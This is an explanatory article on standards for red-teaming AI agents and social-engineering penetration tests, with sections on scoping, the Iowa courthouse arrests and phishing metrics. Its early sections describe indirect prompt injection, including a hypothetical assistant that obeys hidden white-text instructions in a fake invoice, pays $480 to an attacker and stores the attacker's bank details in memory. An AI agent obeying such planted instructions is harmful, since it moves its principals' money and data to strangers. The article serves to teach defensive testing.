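# Professional standards for red-teaming AI agent products

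## What does it mean to red-team an AI agent, and how is it like testing people?

Red-teaming an AI agent means attacking it with permission, as a real adversary would, to learn what harm that adversary could do through it. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as mail, a browser or a payment system. The agent product includes the model, the surrounding software, the tools and their permissions, any memory the agent keeps between tasks, and the safeguards. An attacker may need a weakness in only one of these. The company that makes the model is the provider, and the company that deploys the agent is the operator. Anyone else whose systems or data the agent touches is a third party.

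Most of the vocabulary for red-teaming AI agents comes from computer security. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find and prove weaknesses. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards body NIST, divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the client and the testers agree on the scope (what the testers may attack, and between which dates) and the rules of engagement, a signed document on how the test may run and when it must stop. The attack phase distinguishes a penetration test from a scan, because the testers exploit the possible holes that a scanner would only list. Red-teaming starts from the adversary's goal. NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorized to imitate a potential adversary's attack and demonstrate its effects to the defenders.

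Some of these attacks require almost no technology. A tester phones the help desk, poses as an employee who has forgotten a password, and asks for a new one. This is social engineering, which means deceiving people into revealing information or granting access. The false story is called a pretext. The 2008 guide defines social engineering as tricking someone into revealing information. A later definition in NIST's *social engineering* entry adds unauthorized access and fraud, so it also covers tricking a clerk into paying a false invoice.

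The counterpart for language models is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the agent (direct injection) or plant it in content the agent will read later, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The agent ends up following instructions in the source's text even though the source has no authority to direct it.

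Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text, from which it predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. The model receives the developer's instruction and the candidate's CV together. If the CV contains a hidden line telling the system to approve the candidate, nothing in the model marks that line as data rather than an instruction.

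### A wrong payment without a break-in

A hypothetical firm of 400 people has bought an AI assistant for its staff. The assistant reads staff email and web pages, keeps a memory, sends email, and approves payments under $500 without asking anyone. On a Monday morning, an employee in accounts tells it to deal with the invoices that came in over the weekend.

The assistant finds four invoices, three of them genuine. The fourth imitates a $480 invoice from the firm's cleaning contractor. Under the signature is a paragraph meant for software, written in white on a white background so that the employee would see only blank space. According to this paragraph, the contractor has changed banks, the finance department has approved the change, and the assistant should save the new account number and pay today. The assistant receives the message's text without its colour, in the same context as the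 employee's request, so the paragraph looks like part of the job. It calls the payment tool, and because the sum is below the limit for human review, $480 goes to the attacker without anyone checking. The assistant also saves the new account number in its memory, which may redirect the contractor's next real invoice as well. The employee gets a short message saying that four invoices have been paid.

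Nobody stole a password or ran code on the firm's servers. The logs show an authorized program using an authorized tool within its limit.

Criminals already send mail of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI that summarizes the inbox. The AI was supposed to add a false priority action changing a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire the money. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The scammers sent ordinary fraudulent invoices of about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, and added an invisible instruction for any agent that read the message. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley,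 2026) covers a version aimed only at people, with more than a million emails in which supposed executives told accounts staff to pay nearly $50,000. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found similar hidden text on websites, meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Such reports show that criminals are trying, but give little evidence of how often they succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a success rate for one email, which outside researchers had shown the company. The email posed as a follow-up about restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorization to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". It worked half the time in testing. That figure covers only this email, from 2025, and a user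 who had asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail and check every source on a topic. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns against very broad requests involving email for this reason, and the accounts employee's request was also broad.

### The confused deputy, and what counts as getting in

The assistant acted as a "confused deputy", security engineers' term since the 1980s for a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that rented out time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite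 that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having some authority from the system and some from the user, with no way to express which it was using. His remedy was to make the user hand over the right to write to a file together with the file's name. The firm's assistant has a worse version of this problem, because its power to pay comes from the firm while the words that steer the payment come from a stranger with no authority at all. Hardy's compiler could at least distinguish the file name from the rest of its input. David C calls language models inherently confusable because they cannot reliably make such distinctions, and he puts more trust in fixed rules outside the model. One rule he passes on is to cut the agent's privileges, while it processes someone's text, to those of the person who wrote it. Under that rule,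 the assistant could read the contractor's invoice but could not pay it in the same step.

It is less obvious whether the planted email counts as a penetration. A conventional tester proves success with a stolen file, raised privileges or a command line on someone else's server, none of which is present here. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (July 2026) proposed a wider criterion. For a system that a learned model helps to control, they count as penetration any feasible way, under an explicit threat model, of inducing behaviour that violates an operational objective. An operational objective is an outcome the system has to preserve even under attack. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have.

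Four conditions must all hold. The table shows how they apply to the planted invoice and to an ordinary mistake, in which the assistant misreads a genuine bill for $408 and pays $480.

| Condition | Planted invoice | Misread bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feasible path for an adversary | Anyone can email the firm | None |
| A defined threat model | An outsider who wants money and can send mail, with no account at the firm | None: nobody attacked |
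| Observable behaviour shaped by the model | The payment and the new memory entry | The overpayment |
| Violation of an operational objective | Money went to an account that no employee had confirmed | Possibly, if the firm had set an objective on amounts |

The misread bill also costs the firm money, but it is not a penetration. Models go wrong for many reasons without an attacker, including ambiguous input, noise and limited training data, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues leave such failures to quality assurance. They also separate cases that a careless report would confuse. If the assistant had tried to pay and a bank-details check had stopped it, the finding would be "behavioral susceptibility", because the attacker influenced the agent but did not achieve an objective. If the trick worked only under certain permissions, it would be a conditional penetration. Since the same email may work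 on one run and fail on the next, they want the evidence to include the number of trials and the success rate.

The argument for this definition is conceptual and rests on a worked example, an assistant that sorts security alerts. The definition's weakness is that someone has to write down a specific objective before the test; the proposal rejects "the system should be safe" as too vague. A firm that never wrote a rule about new bank details would struggle to prove that the planted email broke one, and a seller who wanted a clean result could choose objectives that are easy to meet. But the definition departs less from existing practice than it appears to, because social engineers have long counted a clerk's wrong act as a successful attack even when no server was compromised.

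### How far the agent resembles a deceived employee

OpenAI defines prompt injection as a kind of social engineering specific to conversational AI. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to that worker or threaten them. A sensible employer assumes that some of the lies will work and caps the refunds. The firm's $500 limit is the same kind of control.

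The attack itself is often persuasion. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, gives more mixed evidence. It lists impersonated authority and emotional manipulation among the entrants' strategies, and fraudsters use both on people. But payloads inside plausible content reached their goal in 3.4% of attempts, the same rate as blunt orders to override the rules, so a good pretext gave no advantage on average in that contest.

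The clerk and the assistant are both allowed to pay invoices, and the attacker works through them to use that permission instead of stealing it.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder, a technology news site, called that comparison misleading. The causes do differ. A clerk can be fooled about who sent an invoice but knows that an invoice is not an order from the boss, whereas models do not reliably distinguish data from instructions. Researchers disagree on how permanent this defect is. David C thinks it may never go away entirely, while Allahbakhsh and colleagues call separating the two fragile rather than impossible, pointing to work on ranking trusted instructions above untrusted data. For testers, the practical result is much the same for people and models for now, because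 training makes both less likely to be fooled but does not eliminate the risk.

A tester can repeat an attack on an agent far more often than on a person. A clerk may hear a pretext only once or twice before growing suspicious and warning colleagues. An agent can be copied, returned to its starting state and attacked again, as long as the tester also wipes its memory. In the competition, entrants hid payloads in plausible content 103,305 times, more attempts than any workforce could be put through, and 3.4% of them, or about 3,500, succeeded. Repetition lets a tester measure how often an attack works, which a single phone call to a help desk can't show. It also permits adaptive attacks, which the tester revises after seeing how the target and its defences react. Criminals can use the same method, because anyone who can buy the assistant can practise on a private copy and send the firm only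 the email that worked.

An agent can also change overnight when the provider updates the model, whereas people change slowly. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested several models in social engineering scenarios, with and without added prompt injection. On one percentage measure of vulnerability, where higher is worse, adding injection raised GPT-5.4's score from 18.1% to 68.8% and the newer GPT-6's from 16.9% to 42.5%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because it spotted the injection and became more cautious. Opus was therefore the most vulnerable of the three without injection and the least vulnerable with it. Resisting a con artist and resisting a planted command seem to be separate abilities, so a test that treats the agent only as a gullible employee covers just one of them. For most of the models, adding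 injection reduced the money lost because the blunt command cut short the attacker's slower escalation, so losses did not simply follow the vulnerability rate.

The last difference is scale. If a clerk at one company falls for a story, that is weak evidence about clerks elsewhere, but two customers of the same agent product may share a model, its software and its flaws, though their permissions differ. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Manifold Security, a security company, showed that any other browser extension a user had installed could forge a mouse click with six lines of code and make the assistant read that user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because the assistant's software never checked whether the click was real. A test built only on social engineering would have missed this ordinary software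 bug.

### A branch of security testing, or something wider

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red-teaming to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American analysts used red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had teams attack its own classified systems. AI companies did not use the term much until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

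The same three writers think the AI field inherited too little of this. They see red-teaming as a way to think critically about a whole organization, with lawyers and managers taking part, and they think it should start before anyone builds anything. At the 400-person firm, the first question would be whether an assistant that reads email from strangers should be able to make payments at all. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) take the narrower view that AI red-teaming is a specialized branch of cyber red-teaming. They argue that one team should test both the model and conventional parts of the system, such as the mail server, because an attacker will target whichever is weakest. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own bug bounties and its own centres for handling reported flaws.

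All of them object to testing the model alone. Sinha's position is more useful for a product already on sale, because a hired tester can prove by attack that an email makes the agent move money, but not that the firm should have bought something else. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, when testers and their client agree on what the testers are allowed to do.

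## How do security testers get permission to deceive staff?

Conventional penetration testers have detailed guidance on the pre-engagement stage in *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES). PTES is a voluntary guide written by experienced testers, unlike regulator-run schemes such as TIBER-EU for European banks. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) gives planning rules for US federal agencies.

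Security testers' work for clients can look very much like crime. Daniel Dilks, director of operations at the security company Sentinel Intelligence, told Euronews (2025) about one job at a corporate headquarters. His team put on business clothes and fake badges and followed staff through the door in the morning rush. They found an unsecured meeting room, joined the guest Wi-Fi and left a rogue device on the network. Only permission distinguishes such a test from a crime, so it matters a lot who gave the permission and what it covered.

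### From the first meeting to the start date

Suppose the 400-person firm wants to know whether a stranger on the phone could talk its accounts department into changing a contractor's bank details. It signs a contract with a testing company. Under PTES, the next step is usually a scoping meeting, which covers only what the testers will attack. The two companies discuss fees and the rules of engagement in separate meetings, because discussing everything at once tends to confuse people.

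For this firm, the scope might be the accounts department's phones and mailboxes during the first two weeks of March. The rules of engagement might let callers pose as the contractor but not as the police, and require them to hang up if an employee becomes distressed. Scarfone and colleagues divide the paperwork differently. They put both the scope and the logistics in an assessment plan. Their rules of engagement repeat that plan and add permission for acts that the client's own policies forbid, such as attacking its systems. They also want an exclusion list. If the payroll database is too important to risk, the plan should give its name and network address. The plan should also describe any forbidden activity unambiguously.

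Clients often resist naming their targets because they think the tester should have to find them, as a real attacker would. Under PTES, legal risk matters more than realism. Before attacking, the tester has to confirm that the client owns each target, because a machine on the list may belong to a hospital or a government agency.

A client can only give permission for what it owns. The client's email probably runs on a cloud company's computers, alongside the data of other customers, and PTES states that clients "do not speak for their third party providers". The cloud company has to agree to the test separately and name a security contact, in case the testers find a flaw that affects its other customers. Scarfone and colleagues have a similar rule that if part of the client's system sits on someone else's network, the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too.

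PTES has one exception, which lets testers attack without warning the outside company that a client hires to monitor its network. It applies when the client wants to measure how fast that company reacts, because a warning would spoil the measurement. The testers still need to tell the company if they are going to attack equipment it owns.

The client also approves each pretext in writing. PTES notes that real attackers do well with pornography, Viagra and free iPods, which an employer may not want in its staff's inboxes. At the 400-person firm, the client could easily approve the pretext "we've changed banks". A call to say that the clerk's child has been in an accident might work better, but a decent employer would refuse to approve it. The client also answers a questionnaire about how many people the testers will target and whether they may use deception to get into the building. For a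 physical test, the questionnaire also covers whether the guards carry weapons, whether the building has other occupants and whether the testers may pick locks.

Someone must be reachable if the test goes wrong. The PTES emergency list includes the testers and their manager, two technical contacts and a senior manager at the client, and two technical contacts at each target organization, which may not be the client. Each person should give two ways to reach them at any hour. Scarfone and colleagues add that the plan should say who, if anyone, will inform the police. For a secret test, it should also say what happens when staff notice the attack and report it, so that nobody reports it to outside bodies as a real breach. It should also say whether testers stop if they find traces of a real intruder, and who can let them start again.

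Some data, such as medical records, stays off limits even when testers can reach it. PTES compares the problem to proving that you opened a vault without taking the money. A screenshot of a database's structure and file permissions shows that the tester got in, so nobody has to read a patient's file. If testers find illegal material, such as images of child abuse, they report it to the police first and the client second, and take no instructions from the client about it.

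The contract fixes a start date and an end date, and any extra work needs a new signed statement. Under PTES, each tester is also responsible for checking the law wherever the targets are, because the tester will have to answer for breaking it. The last document is the Permission to Test, which the client must sign before testing can begin. It states the scope, and by signing it the client confirms that it knows what the testers will do and accepts that systems may crash. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in every intrusive test. They also suggest a memo of one or two pages that lists the permitted activities and a person to call, which testers can show to anyone who challenges them.

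### What changes when the target is a person

These rules mostly deal with property. An employer can consent to an attack on its own server, but a clerk, unlike a server, has interests to protect, and the testers can't ask for the clerk's consent beforehand without ruining the test. Scarfone and colleagues give little guidance on this. They leave the details of social engineering out of their guide, but they warn that it can embarrass the people targeted and that clients should use the results to improve security, not to single people out.

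In *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) start from the harm to staff, warning that a badly run test can upset employees, invade their privacy, damage their trust in the organization, and lead to lost working time or a lawsuit. They say a test should be realistic, respectful to staff, reliable (meaning it takes up none of employees' productive time), repeatable, and reportable. Realism and respect conflict, because imitating a real con artist involves lying to people who have done nothing wrong.

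The two methods from Dimkov and colleagues handle this conflict by controlling who knows about the test. In both, the tester tries to obtain a particular object. In the first method, the person who looks after the object knows about the test. This suits cases where that person's behaviour isn't being tested, such as a test of how well everyone else protects the chief executive's laptop. In the second, that person doesn't know, so the test also covers their alertness, but it deceives one more employee. Dimkov and colleagues tried the methods over two years at universities, where students set out to obtain marked laptops. The trials are evidence that such tests can run without serious harm, but weaker evidence of how a bank's staff would respond, because universities are open places full of strangers.

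*Refining the POINTER "Human Firewall" Pentesting Framework* (Archibald and Renaud, 2019) checks twelve deception techniques against 17 ethical principles. The techniques come from academic papers, hackers' accounts, industry advice and official guidance, and the principles come from the research literature. The framework, PoinTER, is for small businesses, which rarely have their own security staff. The table shows some of the results.

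| Technique | Decision | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails to staff in general | Keep | No research into individual employees, and no record of who clicked |
| Spear phishing, which uses facts about one person | Only with that person's signed permission | Gathering personal details from social media probably breaks EU privacy law |
| Phishing by text message | Reject | It uses private phone numbers for a purpose their owners never approved |
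| Guessing passwords | Reject | Possibly a crime |
| Reading staff access cards from close by | Reject | The reader could pick up bank card details |
| A visit or phone call under a pretext | Keep | The client approves the story, and any accomplice carries a signed letter |
| USB sticks left for staff to find | Keep | The planted file reports that someone opened it, but not who |

Real criminals use everything in the table, so the filter makes the test less realistic. Archibald and Renaud accept that because they think defenders shouldn't borrow every method from attackers. The decisions reflect their own judgment, and the framework doesn't always follow them. They write that a test email shouldn't look too much like a genuine internal one, because it may feel like entrapment and may cast suspicion on the colleague whose name it uses. Yet several of the emails they then describe are written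 as if from the owner of the business.

PoinTER gives employees part of the truth. A week before the test, the owner tells them that an ethical hacker is coming to test the company's security, but not that they are the ones being tested. The owner also gives them a new mobile number and asks them to keep it confidential. During the test, a caller with an urgent story tries to persuade an employee to reveal the number. The employee has to decide whether to keep it confidential, but a leak harms nobody because the number belongs to a phone on loan from the tester.

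### The Dallas County courthouse

In 2019, two testers went to jail despite having a signed letter of authorization. The most detailed account is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, which their lawyer, Martin Diaz, filed in their lawsuit. It is one side's argument, though much of it cites police video and sworn testimony.

The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. The rules of engagement named Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn as the testers and allowed lock-picking at certain sites, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. Court officials signed a letter for the two men to show to anyone who stopped them, which testers call a "get out of jail free" letter. The officials did not want the local police to know about the test in advance.

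The two men got into the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines and left a business card, and on the morning of 10 September a court employee congratulated them. That night they drove to Adel and found a courthouse door unlocked. They shut and locked it, and got back in without damaging it. According to the filing, they then set off the alarm on purpose and waited for the police.

The officers accepted the letter at first. Five sheriff's deputies and a town police officer came, and a sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed it. The official confirmed that the letter covered the situation, and at 12:54 a.m. a deputy told the two men that they could go. They stayed to chat. Two minutes later the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and told them that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts. He decided to jail them after less than a minute's conversation.

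DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later stated under oath that nobody had told her the state courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known. Prosecutors first charged them with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass in October, and dropped the case on 30 January 2020, as KrebsOnSecurity reported in *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). On 21 January 2026, the county agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle their lawsuit, as Diaz announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026).

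The county had a real argument, because Iowa's counties own and protect the courthouses and only provide space in them for the state courts (Associated Press, 2019). Leonard said that the building "belonged to the taxpayers of Dallas county" and that the state could not authorize a break-in there, according to OODA Loop. The events of that night also looked worse from his office. A dispatcher watched on camera as two men with backpacks wandered through the courtrooms and crouched beside the judges' benches, and the men hid when the first deputy arrived (Goodin, 2019).

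The client didn't stand by its testers either. The courts' technology staff said they believed the men had gone beyond a contract meant to test electronic access to court records, according to the same Associated Press report. The chief justice apologized to the senators for authorizing the tests (Security Today, *Justice Apologizes For Iowa Court System Authorizing Security Vulnerability Testing*, 2019).

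The contract made such a dispute likely. The Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm, hired by the courts to investigate, found the contract's language ambiguous and found misunderstandings over whether it allowed physical tests after business hours. One clause set the hours at 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain Time, although Iowa is on Central Time. Another allowed physical testing "during the day and evening", and the arrest came after midnight. The number of sites is also unclear. The plaintiffs' filing limits the physical attacks to three locations, but De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the courts had authorized them at five.

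The settlement didn't determine who could have given valid permission, so that question remains open. In the filing, Diaz points out that a judge had issued security rules for the building in 2008 and that a committee of court and county staff shared responsibility for it. The sheriff conceded that the courts were a rent-free tenant. The courts may therefore have had some say over security, but they did not own the building.

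The PTES ownership check would have exposed the problem before anyone went to Adel. The courts wanted to see how the police would respond, so not telling them about the test was reasonable in itself. But the similar exception for outside security companies doesn't apply when testers attack something the company owns, and the county owned the doors. The courts could have asked a senior county official other than the sheriff to sign the letter and keep it secret, then added that official to the emergency list.

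A county signature might also have helped with a smaller problem, confirming who the letter's signatories were. Leonard later testified that he didn't believe they worked for the state until a court administrator he knew confirmed it the next morning. The plaintiffs dispute this, because on the video he objects only to the state's authority. If he was telling the truth, an emergency list needs at least one person whom the local police already know. The chief justice later issued new rules for such tests, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*.

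### Whether to deceive staff at all

The software engineer Jacob Kaplan-Moss thinks clients should forbid social engineering altogether. His *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017) describes employees who clicked on a test email and then received formal reprimands or lost system privileges. One was berated in front of the whole company. He has also seen testers threaten support staff when gentler methods failed, and he knows of one who broke an engineer's car window to steal a laptop. Another tester followed an employee home about half a dozen times to attack her home network. She thought she had a stalker, called the police and later quit.

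He estimates that at least half of the tests he knew of that included social engineering involved borderline or plainly inappropriate behaviour, though he acknowledges that his sample may be skewed. He argues that even 5 or 10% would be too high a risk because the client learns so little. Every organization has people who will fall for a phishing email, and the usual response is more training, which he doubts does any good. Archibald and Renaud cite some evidence that supports him. In one study, mock phishing campaigns did not reduce the share of people who fell for such messages, and at one organization a mock campaign caused serious internal distrust. They still kept phishing in their framework because a test without it would miss the method that attackers are most likely to use.

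Kaplan-Moss would use a volunteer instead of tricking an employee. The client secretly picks an employee and, with their consent, has them give the testers their login details. The testers then carry on as if they had obtained the details by phishing. The security team might get 24 hours to notice. If it doesn't, the employee reports that they think they have been phished. Because nobody was tricked, nobody is blamed, and the review afterwards has to address detection and access rights instead of just recommending more training. The exercise also shows what a dishonest employee could do.

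Written rules would deal with part of his complaint. Breaking a car window is outside any sensible scope, and PoinTER would also forbid research into an employee's private life. Rules are less help with the charge that the results are predictable. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment* makes the usual case for deception, that a client who leaves it out ignores a serious threat. But it also concedes that a determined tester rarely fails to trick someone, in which case one more success tells the client very little.

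Deception is more useful for testing a procedure than for testing whether people are gullible. The volunteer's exercise starts after the lie has worked, so it skips every safeguard meant to stop the lie. The 400-person firm may require staff to call a contractor back on the number already on file before changing the contractor's bank details, and everyone in accounts may know the rule. But only a call from an angry "contractor" late on a Friday can show the firm whether a clerk will follow it then. Live tests can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In Adel, the deputies who answered the alarm had trouble getting into the courthouse because their access cards didn't work properly.

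Kaplan-Moss's volunteer is the better choice for testing how quickly a firm would notice a stolen account, and it doesn't require lying to anyone. To test the call-back rule, the firm needs the phone call, with a pretext it has approved and a report that gives the number of clerks who called back but not their names.

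## How do they report the results, and what do the numbers show?

Scarfone and colleagues want the report on a social engineering test to describe the tactics that failed as well as those that worked, in enough detail for the client to adjust its training. Suppose testers have spent two weeks phoning the 400-person firm's accounts department, posing as the cleaning contractor. If an angry call on a Friday got the bank details changed and a polite call on a Tuesday didn't, the firm learns when staff skip its call-back rule. If the report listed only the successes, the firm would miss that difference, and the rule would look useless even if staff had followed it on most calls.

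Following the guide's warning against singling people out takes more than deleting names. In a department of eight clerks, "the employee who took the call at 4:50 on Friday" identifies the person. Yet the testers need such details. Scarfone and colleagues tell them to log every step, with the date and time, the tester's name, the target and the tool. The client can use the log to tell the testers' actions from a real intruder's, and the testers can use it to defend themselves if someone blames them for a crash. The guide recommends encrypting this material and limiting who can open it, partly because a list of a client's weaknesses would be very useful to a criminal.

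### One test, two reports

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting* section splits the report in two. One part, the executive summary, is for the people who oversee security. It gives the purpose of the test, how far the testers got towards the agreed goals, an overall risk rating, some statistics and a prioritized plan for fixing the problems. If the goals changed during the test, the summary has to list the changes, and the letter that approved them goes in an appendix.

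The technical report is for the people who will fix the problems, and it covers the scope, the path of each attack, the damage an attacker could have done and the remedy. Under PTES, the results of phishing tests should include a timeline, the targets, the ratio of successes to failures and the level of access the testers gained. The report should also list the defences that worked. These include human detection as well as firewalls and logs, so the report should cover employees who became suspicious as well as those who didn't.

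PTES gives privacy less protection than Scarfone and colleagues' guide does. It calls for testers to report any information they found linking particular people to the client, including how they found it. To follow both guides, a client would have to keep that part of the report from those people's managers.

Under both guides, the report should trace each fault to its cause. If a server lacks an update, for example, the cause may be that nobody is responsible for updates. PTES states, "Root Cause is never a patch." Similarly, the clerk who changed the bank details may have been unable to follow the call-back rule because the contractor's number on file was out of date. In *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests*, Kaplan-Moss calls "human error" an unsatisfying and unproductive root cause, though he finds that people who fall for a test still tend to take it as a personal failure.

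The risk rating is less exact than it looks, because the testers choose the scoring method before each test and may use one of their own. The sample summary in PTES gives its imaginary client a seven, an "elevated" risk, because the testers found one high-risk weakness and several medium ones and their directed attack succeeded. That score can help a client decide how urgently to act, but a seven from another testing company may mean something else.

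Scarfone and colleagues point out that after a firm makes repairs, testers can confirm them only by repeating the original test exactly. This is easy with a server, but clerks remember the last call and have probably told their coworkers about it, so the testers need a new story. If the new story is weaker, the firm will seem to have improved even if it hasn't.

### Why a click rate means little by itself

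This problem affects the click rate, the profession's favourite measure. This rate is the share of people sent a simulated phishing email who click on its link or attachment. It is easy to collect and chart, and managers like to see it fall.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much the share of people fooled depends on the email. It covers eight months of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, with 19,789 employees and ten lures. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Even lures on similar themes differed widely, as an email about enrolling for benefits fooled only 7.6%.

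A security manager who sent the password email in January and the vacation email in February would see the click rate rise seventeenfold among the same staff. If the emails were sent in the opposite order, any training given in between would appear highly effective. Ho and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains part of the earlier evidence in favour of training, because some of those studies tracked click rates over time without an untrained comparison group.

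Click rates also depended on the email's content in other field experiments. In one, summarized in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, researchers sent emails to 7,225 undergraduates. The version that threatened their course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions. The review also covers a 2018 study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson of nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 staff at a British public body. Emails that invoked authority or urgency drew more clicks, and authority had the stronger effect.

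Organizations don't all count the same thing. Ho and colleagues counted a click as a failure. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), which reports an earlier Swiss trial, also counts "dangerous actions", such as typing a password into the fake page. Employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails but took a dangerous action on 4.1%, so counting only dangerous actions would lower the reported failure rate by more than a quarter. Software can also add false clicks. At UC San Diego Health, a misconfigured setting let Microsoft's security software open some of the links, and the researchers had to remove those visits from the data.

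The number of emails also matters. In the first month at UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and fell for the last. The cumulative figure matters more to a criminal who can keep emailing the same staff, and a report on a single campaign can't provide it.

### How to rate a lure

NIST developed the Phish Scale to put click rates in context. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to rate, in two parts, how difficult a phishing email is to detect.

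The rater first counts cues, which are features that might give the email away. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, hidden web addresses, generic greetings and offers that are too good to be true. Each instance counts separately, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. The rater labels 1 to 8 cues "few", 9 to 14 "some", and 15 or more "many". Fewer cues make an email harder to detect.

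The second part, premise alignment, measures how well the story fits the recipients' work. The rater scores each of five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The rater then adds up the first four, which make the email more convincing, and subtracts the fifth, which is the training or warnings that recipients have already had. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

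Two invented emails to the firm's accounts department serve as examples. The first congratulates the reader on winning a holiday. It contains three spelling mistakes, and its subject line promises a cruise while the text promises a weekend in Paris. The name "Prize Department" hides a webmail address, and the words "Claim here" hide a web address. The email has no logo, clumsy formatting and no contact details. It opens with "Dear winner", says the reader was specially chosen, asks for a passport number, demands a reply today and withdraws the offer at midnight. Including the offer of a free holiday, the email has 15 cues.

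The second email appears to come from the cleaning contractor. It greets the clerk by name, says the contractor has changed banks, and asks the clerk to open a form before Friday's payment run. One letter in the sender's domain is wrong, which counts as both a spelling irregularity and a spoofed domain. The copied logo, the hidden web address, the deadline and the imitation of a business process bring the total to six.

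| Step | Holiday prize | New bank details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cues | 15 (many) | 6 (few) |
| Imitates a workplace process | 0 | 8 |
| Relevant to the recipients' work | 0 | 8 |
| Fits current events | 2 (summer is coming) | 4 (payments go out on Friday) |
| Makes people worry about not clicking | 2 | 4 |
| Earlier training or warnings | 6 | 4 |
| Premise alignment | 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 − 6 = −2 (weak) | 8 + 8 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 20 (strong) |
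| Difficulty | Least difficult | Very difficult |

Half the department opening the link in the second email would be bad but not surprising, whereas half of them claiming the holiday would mean the firm had a more basic problem.

The rating depends on both the email and its audience. Warehouse staff don't handle suppliers' bank details, so for them the second email might score 0, 0, 0 and 2 on the first four elements. With the same 4 for training, its alignment drops to −2 and its difficulty to moderate. A firm that sends everyone the same email and reports one click rate is therefore averaging across groups for whom the email's difficulty differs.

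The scale's cue count is flawed because it includes urgency and posing as a boss. Adding either one makes an email more likely to be rated easier to spot, yet Williams, Hinds and Joinson found that urgency and authority make people click more. Dawkins and Jacobs acknowledge that a cue may either alert a reader or compel a click, but the scale counts both kinds the same way. The alignment scores also depend on someone's judgement of how relevant an email is to its recipients, and the guide encourages organizations to adapt the method. A firm can still use the scale fairly consistently from month to month, but its ratings are harder to compare with another firm's.

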